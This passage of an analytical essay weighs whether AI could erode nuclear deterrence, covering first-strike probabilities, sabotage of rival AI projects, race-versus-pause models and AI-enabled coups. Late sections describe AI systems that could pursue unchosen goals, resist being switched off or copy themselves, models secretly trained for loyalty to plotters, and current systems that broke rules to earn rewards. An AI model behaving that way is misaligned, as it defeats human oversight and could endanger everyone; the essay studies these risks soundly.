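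By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors to defend against long-range missiles, and each has about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at every incoming missile, it would have a 96% chance of stopping each one, assuming the interceptors fail independently. But it would run out after 11 missiles, and its chance of stopping all 11 would be only about 63%. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's.

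A perfect missile defence wouldn't stop weapons that arrive by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Fearon thinks Russia is developing it partly because it worries about American missile defence. If so, Russia began to respond decades before that defence could have stopped a large attack.

### How certain an attacker would have to be

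If a country has 300 warheads and a rival's attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, three warheads survive on average. If the chances are independent, the probability that none survives is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
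| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

To have a 90% chance of destroying all 300, the attacker would need about a 99.965% chance of destroying each one.

Missile defence would make a disarming first strike easier, because an attack and a defence that were each inadequate alone might be enough together. If an attack destroyed each warhead with 99% probability and missile defence then stopped 90% of the survivors, one warhead in 1,000 would get through on average. The attacker's chance of escaping retaliation would rise from 5% without missile defence to 74% with it. This is why Pimpale thinks missile defence is essential to such a strike.

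In reality, the chances wouldn't be independent. Suppose the 300 warheads are on ten submarines with 30 each, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each submarine. Three warheads still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises to about 90%. If the attack fails, however, at least 30 warheads survive rather than a few.

It also means that one mistake could ruin the whole attack. Suppose an attacker calculates that it has a 99.99% chance of destroying each warhead, but there is a 10% chance that the rival has a countermeasure the attacker doesn't know about, such as a very good decoy, that would save at least one warhead. The attacker's chance of complete success is then about 87%. Better weapons could never raise it above 90%, because the remaining risk comes from what the attacker doesn't know.

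Practice normally reveals mistakes in a plan of attack, but no country can rehearse destroying another's nuclear forces. Even testing malware on the rival's command network might look like the start of a war. The attacker would have to rely on simulations, whose accuracy is limited by its knowledge of the rival's secrets. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) points out that the defender knows its own forces much better and can test countermeasures on them.

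Lalwani doubts that a president would stake the country on an AI system having found every Chinese nuclear weapon. Leaders might trust AI more as it proved right about other things, but a good record in mathematics or weather forecasting would be weak evidence that it could detect a rival's deception.

### Whether cheap engineering could reverse the costs

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that a disarming first strike is physically possible but prohibitively expensive. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he expects that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s.

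Pimpale bases his argument on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to counter each weapon the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, defence would be cheaper than attack. The country with better AI might then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with enough satellites and underwater drones to search for hidden weapons. Pimpale also expects more accurate missiles with smaller warheads, which could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to attack.

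He cites the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, as evidence that costs could fall this far. Research and development make up 28 to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22%. AI could do much of this work. The rest is spent on making and launching rockets, which also involves some office work.

Pimpale's example requires a hundredfold reduction in the interceptor's cost, but his figures support a smaller saving. A tenfold reduction would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. Even if AI did all the companies' research and administration for nothing, their total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of what they are now, so manufacturing would have to become much cheaper too. He gives a reason to think some of it could. A navigation sensor for a satellite can cost over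 $100,000 although its parts cost only a few thousand, because testing and development are so expensive.

But a very rich country wouldn't need to reverse the cost ratio. If interceptors and missiles cost the same, a country with ten times its rival's budget could outspend it. Pimpale's argument is therefore more convincing if an AI lead also makes the leading country's economy much larger.

Timing is a bigger problem for Pimpale's argument. He estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare a disarming first strike after gaining a big enough AI lead. China's best models are now only months behind America's. If that gap stayed the same, China would match the AI America started with long before America finished preparing. Pimpale also assumes that Russia would rely on freely available models several years behind the best ones, but the best free models are currently only months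 behind too. Russia would still be short of chips and factories, so good models alone might not protect its ability to retaliate.

A country that expected to lose its ability to retaliate could build more missiles and submarines, seek a treaty or try to disrupt the leading country's AI projects. Pimpale thinks building more weapons would help only for a while, because the leader could defeat each new weapon more cheaply than its rival could build it. He expects the leader to have little reason to sign a treaty that only protected its rival. But he accepts that preserving the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than building a defence against retaliation.

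### Fearon's and Geist's doubts

Fearon thinks the attack is too complicated for anyone to be confident that it would work. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform correctly on the first attempt. Replacing the people with machines would add more hardware and software that could fail.

He also objects to arguments that assume AI has whatever power the conclusion requires. If AI could control the minds of a rival's leaders, he says, nuclear deterrence might not be among the five biggest problems. He thinks even a superintelligence would have limits. For example, it couldn't predict a general's choice made by a private coin toss. A mobile launcher's crew could choose its route the same way, although satellites might still see where the launcher went.

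Fearon's argument is about countries that have arranged their nuclear forces to survive an attack, which some have done much better than others. AI might let a country disarm North Korea, which has a small arsenal and no submarines on regular nuclear patrol, long before it could disarm Russia. The United States would have to overcome both Russia and China to dominate the world, and an attack on one would warn the other.

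In his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Lin reviews, RAND researcher Edward Geist doubts that collecting more data would let a computer find every weapon. Some of the data would be false, because sensors fail and enemies lie. To decide which reports to ignore, the computer would need a theory of how the enemy was deceiving it. If that theory was wrong, more data might not help.

The second difficulty is the amount of computing required. Suppose a military has 60 sightings, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy. That makes 2<sup>60</sup> possible combinations, or about a billion billion. New sensors can rule out some combinations, but they also add reports to reconcile. In the worst case, the calculation could take far longer than the launchers stay in one place.

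Lin admires the argument but notes that it applies to the hardest possible cases, while real ones may be easier, and that a computer can often find a nearly correct answer much faster than a perfect one. Arguments of this kind also usually assume that nobody will discover a much faster method of calculation. Geist therefore gives a good reason to doubt that AI would be guaranteed to find everything, but a weaker reason to think it would fail in any particular case.

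A country might win an ordinary battle with nearly correct information from AI, but in a disarming first strike, a small error could mean missing a submarine. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

### Whether limiting the damage is enough

An attacker might not insist on destroying every weapon. Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute among nuclear strategists over how much partial success matters. Most academics think it makes little difference whether a first strike destroys half of a rival's weapons or 90%, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. The other view, which has long been US government policy, is that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so it is worth being able to limit the damage. Its supporters add that a country's threats are more credible if its rival believes the country could survive a nuclear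 war.

Whether a rival could still retaliate depends heavily on the size of its arsenal. An attack that destroyed 90% of a rival's usable warheads would leave China with about 62 or Russia with about 440. If it destroyed 99%, China would have about six left and Russia about 44.

The Berlin crisis of 1961 offers some evidence of how much risk of retaliation leaders will accept. White House officials studied a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, which had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. They thought the attack had a fair chance of destroying most of the Soviet long-range forces, but retaliation might still kill millions of Americans. Kennedy did not attack, but a more ruthless leader, or one who expected to lose everything by waiting, might decide differently.

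If the leading country could limit the damage from a rival's retaliation, it could gain bargaining power even if it never attacked. The rival might give way on a disputed island or an ally's security because it no longer believed the leading country was too frightened to fight. But the rival would have much less reason to give up its own territory or government while it could still destroy several cities. Limiting damage would therefore probably make a strong country more dangerous without giving it control of a nuclear-armed rival.

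### If AI advances faster than rivals can adapt

Almost all the countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy says the crucial comparison is between how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened countries adapt. If the advantage comes first, their nuclear forces are vulnerable for a period.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, argues that such periods have been rare because weapons have improved slowly enough for rivals to protect their forces. If superintelligence automated military research, one country could get decades ahead before its rivals reacted. The long record of successful countermeasures would then be a poor guide to the future.

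Physical work would slow the development of new weapons. If half the time needed to develop a weapon goes on building and testing it, AI that did all the design work instantly would only double the speed of development. Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually become the bottleneck, even with infinitely capable AI. A sudden breakthrough is therefore most worrying where it requires little new equipment. A country might use better software to find launchers in satellite images it already has, or to break into a command network. Winter-Levy thinks its rivals might not know anything had changed.

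A government that suspected a breakthrough could also respond quickly, sending submarines to sea and moving its launchers out of their bases within days. Before its rival noticed, the attacker would have to be sure that its new method worked, without being able to test it realistically. The Modern War Institute expects that such leads may be brief and hard to judge at the time. Very fast AI progress makes a disarming first strike much more plausible, but the attacker would still risk losing its own cities if the method failed.

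### The encryption discoveries of late 2026

Recent discoveries about encryption suggest how suddenly AI could create an advantage. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on results that its unreleased Claude models found. One describes a new way for quantum computers to attack the mathematics behind two American encryption standards. The attack would need at least 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum bits, which would take more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 cryptographers found that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. The panel still expects the attack to improve.

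Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption now in use. An American official said the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's published work, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat", but also signed a joint statement saying they were not "an immediate and widespread threat". Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency, said there had been a new and "valid" discovery. He said it was unexpected but broadly within the range of scenarios his agency had considered (CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*). Neither government has said which encryption is affected.

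These events support part of the fast-progress argument. AI found weaknesses the public didn't know about, and a few companies and governments learned the details first. A government that kept such a discovery secret might be able to use it against a rival. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA's advice covered systems for military command and weapons, and said some hardware might need replacing. Fixing weaknesses also takes much longer than finding them. Past changes of encryption took 10 to 15 years, a US government cryptographer says in The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption* (2026), and Britain doesn't expect to finish the current change until 2035.

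But defenders had started adopting the newer encryption before the discoveries. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, says 73% of the human traffic on its network already uses it. One country may not hold the advantage for long, because the US government expects its adversaries to gain similar AI, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

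Breaking a rival's encryption would also not be enough to disarm it. An intruder might read messages or forge orders, but would still have to find the rival's submarines. Fearon suggests that governments could protect nuclear orders with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. No computer can break a secret code that is truly random, as long as the message, and used only once. The encryption discoveries are good evidence that AI can create a sudden secret advantage, but they do little to show that such an advantage could prevent nuclear retaliation.

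### Signs that deterrence was eroding

Some preparations for a disarming first strike would be hard to hide, such as putting thousands of interceptors in orbit or building huge fleets of underwater drones. The United States is already working on an ambitious missile defence system called Golden Dome, and according to Pimpale the country will launch the first of a new group of radar satellites in 2028. The interceptors' price and their performance in tests against many missiles with realistic decoys would be more informative than their number. If interceptors became cheaper than the missiles they were meant to stop, Pimpale's argument would look much stronger.

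Better software would leave no such trace. American aircraft confirmed the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and the Modern War Institute points out that there is no equivalent for detecting superintelligence. Governments could learn more by testing AI on their own forces. A navy could use it to hunt its own submarines, and an army could use it to look for its own launchers in satellite images. Regular success in these searches would be strong evidence that hiding no longer worked, though the government would probably keep the results secret.

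The behaviour of nuclear powers could also provide a warning. Horowitz (2026) thinks that states with less confidence in their second-strike capability are more likely to adopt AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate too fast for people to control. A government might also build more warheads, let junior officers order a launch or set up automatic retaliation. These steps would show that its leaders were worried, but the worry could be mistaken. Russia, for example, worked on Poseidon when American defences could still stop only a few missiles.

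The evidence would be much stronger if a nuclear-armed country gave up territory, its government or its nuclear weapons because a country with better AI had threatened it.

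## Whether rivals would strike first, and whether the race makes nuclear war likelier

A country that seemed about to dominate the world with AI could provoke its rivals into attacking its AI projects. If it retaliated, two nuclear powers would be at war. The fear of domination therefore adds to the risk of nuclear war, even if AI could never make domination possible.

Even if no country tries to dominate the others, AI could also make nuclear war more likely by changing how armed forces detect attacks and how quickly leaders have to respond.

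### Why rivals might not trust a promise

War destroys so much that two governments should usually both prefer a deal to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gives reasons why they sometimes fight anyway. One is the commitment problem, in which a rising state can't credibly promise not to use the power it will gain.

Suppose A and B both want something worth 100 points. They are equally strong, and each would lose 10 points in a war. Each can expect 40 points from a war (half of 100, minus 10), so both prefer to split the prize and get 50. But B is about to develop much better AI, which will raise its chance of winning a war to 90%. A will then expect nothing from fighting (10% of 100, minus 10), so B will be able to take the whole prize without a fight. If A foresees this, a war now looks better than a peace that will soon leave it with nothing. B would promise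 to keep sharing, since a war now would hurt it too, but A couldn't hold B to the promise later.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make a similar argument about superintelligence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say an American promise to use it only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example.

Nuclear weapons make a preventive war less attractive because they make it much more destructive. If a war would do 60 points of damage to A instead of 10, A can expect to lose 10 points overall by fighting now, which is worse than letting B take the whole prize later. But this holds only if A could survive losing the prize. A government that expected its rival to overthrow it might still choose to fight.

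AI could also lead each side to overestimate its chances of winning, another of Fearon's causes of war. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder for inspectors to count than missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. They add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. AI might eventually reduce the risk of war by monitoring treaties or making promises binding, but rivals might be most afraid before such AI exists.

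### Striking now or waiting

Suppose a government regards a nuclear war as a loss of 100 points and domination by a rival as a loss of 50. If it waits, its expected loss is 50 times the chance that the rival will dominate it. If it launches an attack that is certain to end the rival's AI projects, its expected loss is 100 times the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. The table shows how much risk of nuclear war the government would accept.

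| Chance of domination if it waits | Expected loss from waiting | It strikes if the chance of nuclear war is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| 20% | 10 | 10% |
| 60% | 30 | 30% |
| 90% | 45 | 45% |

A government that thought domination was as bad as nuclear war would accept twice as much risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expressed roughly that view.

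An attack that only delays the rival is much less attractive than one that ends its projects. Suppose the chance of domination is 50% and the chance that an attack leads to nuclear war is 10%. The expected loss is then 25 points from waiting and 10 from an attack that ends the rival's projects. But if the attack only reduces the chance of domination to 40%, the expected loss from attacking is 28 points (10 from the risk of nuclear war and 18 from the remaining risk of domination), so waiting is better.

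Waiting also lets a government learn more and strike later if it has to. But a government can't count on striking later if it thinks the rival will soon be too strong to attack, which is why a fast intelligence explosion would be so dangerous.

All these figures reflect what the government believes, which may be badly wrong. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said in September 2026 that the United States led China in AI by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". Comparisons of public models put the lead at only a few months. Trump may have been boasting, but a Chinese leader who believed him would have more reason to fear waiting.

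### Why leaders might hold back

Governments have often considered preventive attacks on nuclear programmes and have sometimes carried them out. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons.

Governments have been more careful with stronger opponents. In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy asked the Soviet Union whether it would help stop China from getting the bomb, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. The following year, a month before China's first nuclear test, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. In 1969, after border clashes with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union never attacked them, although China's arsenal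 was still small. These cases suggest that even a little nuclear deterrence makes preventive war much less likely.

Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that leaders would attack a rival's AI projects. Many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not work. Both leading AI countries also have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either starting a war over computer research that looked harmless.

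The first reason could disappear quickly if AI kept improving, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would give the United States and China another reason to fight over the island, and a war there could begin without an attack on data centres.

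### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states even if the rival lost control of it. They therefore expect states to disable a dangerous project rather than wait for it to succeed. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

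Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly severe attacks that a state could make on a rival's AI project. The state first spies on the project. Its hackers or agents then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail, so that the model performs poorly. If this isn't enough, the state openly attacks the data centres' cooling or power supply. It can then fire missiles at the data centres and, as a last resort, threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. The researchers think missiles would probably be unnecessary, and cite the precedent of Stuxnet, a computer worm that secretly damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium.

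They think the leading AI countries are already in this position because data centres are hard to protect. Putting one underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers might still get in.

But they don't expect the arrangement to stay stable on its own. They want governments to tell each other how they would respond to different kinds of project, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify those data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Inspections would help states leave ordinary AI services alone. AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site was following the rules, which would protect its secrets.

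The name deliberately resembles mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens an attack before the rival has done any harm, rather than retaliation afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja intend MAIM to last only some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

### The case against MAIM

States may not be able to tell when a rival is trying to gain dominance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two opposite mistakes. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and think it was close to superintelligence. Or they might miss a new kind of AI that made real progress with few chips. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 surprised senior American policymakers, even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. Each side might also attack because it feared that the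 other was about to.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM, and say inspections would improve the information. This is a good answer if the inspections happen, but without them covert sabotage could make the problem worse. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to disguise an attack. A government might therefore mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate, or miss real sabotage and so not be deterred by it.

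Other critics say that MAIM lacks clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that a state should expect sabotage if AI begins to do its AI research without human involvement. They add that vague threats can work too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a power grid failure is easy to see, while outsiders might not notice when AI, which already writes most of the code at leading AI companies, took over the rest of the research.

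David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, objects that fully automated research might reach superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put this at months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if necessary.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well try. If sabotage works 80% of the time, a state that tries still has a one-in-five chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project would be expensive and would slow it down. They add that if the state still refused to negotiate, its rivals would know its intentions and could justify stronger measures, though many of the critics worry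 about exactly those measures.

Sabotage might also delay a rival only briefly. Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within months. An AI company could keep copies of its model in several places, so destroying one data centre might not set it back far.

Escalation is the most serious problem. Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence, but a country whose data centres were sabotaged would probably disagree. They also acknowledge that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

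MAIM is more convincing as a prediction that rivals will spy on and hack each other's AI projects than as a plan for keeping the peace. Secret hacking is cheap and deniable, but it may only delay a project. Missiles would do more damage, but they would be far more likely to start the war MAIM is supposed to prevent.

### When a pause is in a country's own interest

If both countries stopped trying to build superintelligence, neither would need to sabotage the other. Critics of a moratorium say each country would be better off racing, whatever the other did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to find out when this is true.

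In the model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. A country that wins safely gets 1, and the other gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, in which case both countries lose C. A country that pauses avoids causing this disaster but is more likely to lose the race. The choice also depends on how far ahead one country is and how uncertain it is whether anyone can build superintelligence.

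Their formulas give the following results for two equally advanced countries. The costs are multiples of the benefit of winning safely.

| Situation | Both race if losing control costs less than | Both pause if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser gets 30% of the benefit, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

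Between the two thresholds, each country would pause if it trusted the other to pause and race otherwise, so inspections and diplomacy could decide the outcome. Above the higher threshold, each country would pause even if the other raced. The critics are therefore right only if leaders think the harm from losing control would be fairly small compared with the benefits of winning.

A large lead creates a different problem, because the leader may pause while the follower keeps racing. In the model, this happens at costs from about 1.4 to 3.6 when the winner takes everything, uncertainty is low and the lead is 0.2 on the model's scale. The leader has room to be careful, while the follower sees its only chance to overtake.

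In Roussel and colleagues' model, neither country can attack the other, so the model can show when pausing is better than racing but not when a country would prefer a preventive strike. It also treats the choice as a single decision, whereas real governments could pause for a year and then reconsider. Two of the seven researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

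They think the room for a moratorium is limited today but growing as people become more afraid of losing control of AI. Their evidence includes warnings from experts, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This evidence reflects the views of experts and the public more than those of the leaders who would have to agree to a pause. In September 2026 Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

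China's intentions are less clear. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, and they warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

### How AI could make nuclear forces more dangerous

Governments might also make nuclear war more likely by using AI in their armed forces. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, sets out the arguments on both sides in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

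One danger is that leaders would have less time to decide. Armies want AI partly because it would let them act faster than their enemies. A government that might lose a conventional war within hours could fear having no time to decide carefully whether to use nuclear weapons. It might plan to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, or let military commanders launch them without its approval. Either policy would make retaliation more certain, but would also make it easier for a false alarm or a frightened officer to start a nuclear war.

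Another danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. Horowitz cites an experiment in which people monitoring instruments with a very reliable but imperfect automated assistant did worse than those without one. They missed events the assistant did not report, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other information that was always correct. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, after their systems wrongly identified the planes as enemy missiles.

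AI that watches for nuclear attacks would be especially hard to trust, because no nuclear power has ever suffered one and engineers would have to train it on simulations. Most warnings from even a very accurate system would be false. Suppose it never misses an attack and gives a false alarm only once every 1,000 days, and the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in 100,000. About 99 of every 100 warnings will then be false. An officer whose AI system had worked perfectly for two years might not doubt its warning the way Petrov doubted his computer's in 1983.

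Horowitz also gives reasons for optimism. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders want to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to such a decision. AI might detect a launch sooner, giving leaders more time to think, and it doesn't get tired or angry.

He thinks both sides of this debate could be right at different times. People tend to expect too much of a new technology at first, then trust it too little after it disappoints them. Eventually they learn what it can and can't do. Nuclear risk would be highest in the first period, because a government might rely on AI that wasn't ready.

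How much risk a government takes may depend on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Faster or more automatic systems raise the risk of accidents, and they offer less to a country that is sure it can retaliate than to one that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes of a war. Horowitz thinks this may explain why American officials have been wary of using AI in nuclear forces, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted. His argument is a reasonable prediction, but there is little evidence yet about how armed forces will use AI in this area.

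If Horowitz is right, an AI race could make accidental nuclear war more likely even if no country ever became able to disarm another, because a government would only have to believe that its submarines and launchers were no longer safe. Better protection for those weapons would therefore reduce the risk of accidental war as well as deliberate attack.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

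The clearest written commitment on AI and nuclear weapons came in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. China's official summary made the same point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024).

Trump and Xi agreed on further steps in Washington in September 2026. CBS News reports that the two governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November. According to China's written account, they would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, later said he expected the dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay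 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is a much broader promise than the one in 2024, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) China's state news agency said only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that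 neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check it.

Even a written promise to involve humans would not prevent automation bias, because an officer who approved whatever the AI recommended would still meet its terms. The agreements also do nothing about the commitment problem, since neither country has promised to limit its AI or to let the other inspect its data centres.

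The incident channel could be more useful. If a training run failed mysteriously, or one country's AI broke into the other's military networks by mistake, the two governments could talk before either retaliated. But this would work only if both governments answered, and Chinese leaders did not answer after the Hainan incident.

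## Who would hold the power, how long it would last and how bad it would be

If one country did overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons and their attempts to stop it, how cruel its rule was and how long it lasted would depend a great deal on who gave orders to its AI.

### Institutions, a small group, a company or AI

In the mildest case, the country's ordinary institutions stay in charge. In a democracy, voters could replace the government and courts could restrain it. But these checks would protect the country's own citizens much better than foreigners, who would have no vote. Britain had an elected Parliament when two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, but nobody in Bengal could vote the British government out. Elections did matter eventually, since British voters chose a new government in 1945 and India became independent two years later.

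A small group might instead seize the country from those institutions. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed many people to cooperate. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove this need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed him rather than the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to them, and armed forces might then adopt those models. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan the coup, hack their opponents and design weapons.

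A coup would make domination worse, because the people willing to carry one out are likely to be ruthless and nobody at home could vote them out. It might also make domination more likely. An elected government would struggle to stop its companies from selling advanced technology abroad, but Forethought points out that a small group could block those sales if obedient AI ran the government and the economy for it. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument that the democracies should win the race, which assumes the winner would remain a democracy.

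A single company is a less likely ruler. Tom Davidson argues in an essay for Forethought that it would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to own more than half of the world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a competitor caught up. Everyone else's capital is worth about $400 trillion, so a company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months would have to double its capital every month. Davidson estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, so the company would need about nine years, though he now thinks an intelligence explosion in software could speed this up a lot. The government would also have strong reasons to intervene, and the order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 suggests that it could. A company that succeeded anyway would answer to its owners rather than to voters, so the result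 would be much like a coup.

The AI itself might also end up holding the power. Developers reward an AI system for what it does in training, but they mostly can't tell why it does it, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Rendall and colleagues fear that a superintelligence could end up with a goal nobody chose, and more power and resources would help it achieve almost any goal. It could harm people without being conscious or hating them, by using up things they need, as engineers who build a dam may flood an anthill. People might not be able to switch it off, because it could persuade them not to or copy itself to other computers. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Today's AI systems are far weaker than a superintelligence, but some have knowingly broken rules to earn a reward in training or testing.

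Losing control of AI changes the comparison more than any other case, because it could kill everyone. It could also begin as a human coup. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* notes that plotters who relied on AI would have to trust it and would have few people to help them control it. They might carry out most of a takeover and then lose power to their own AI.

### Why past empires fell

A state can defeat all its main rivals and still lose power quickly. Qin had done so by 221 BC, and its dynasty was gone by 206 BC. After its first emperor died in 210 BC, officials forged an order that drove his eldest son to suicide so that they could control a weaker heir. Revolts broke out the following year. But the Han dynasty kept much of the Qin system of government and ruled for about four centuries, so an empire can outlast the regime that creates it.

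Other empires fell because they cost too much or lost a war. Britain came out of the Second World War deeply in debt and gave up most of its empire within 20 years. Nazi Germany had no serious internal opposition and ended only because other countries defeated it.

In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the main weakness of totalitarian rule is succession. Stalin and Mao stayed in power until they died, even though millions of their people starved. Conditions were better under later leaders, but the systems softened or collapsed because those leaders were not willing to be as brutal. Many of them had seen that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut its officials off from the outside world, but it would then fall behind its rivals.

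Caplan therefore thinks surveillance would add little to a dictatorship's lifespan, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to frighten the Soviet population. The greater danger to the regime was a secret sceptic who rose through the party. So he worries more about technology that could detect these sceptics, such as brain scans, and about drugs that could keep a dictator alive for centuries.

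His other fear is a totalitarian world government, with no freer country beside it. He puts the chance of a world tyranny lasting a thousand years at 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall over the next millennium, and 25% if it falls to one. But he doubts that one country would use AI to unite the world by force, because he thinks modern communications would spread a breakthrough too quickly for that country to keep it to itself.

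### How AI could make a regime last

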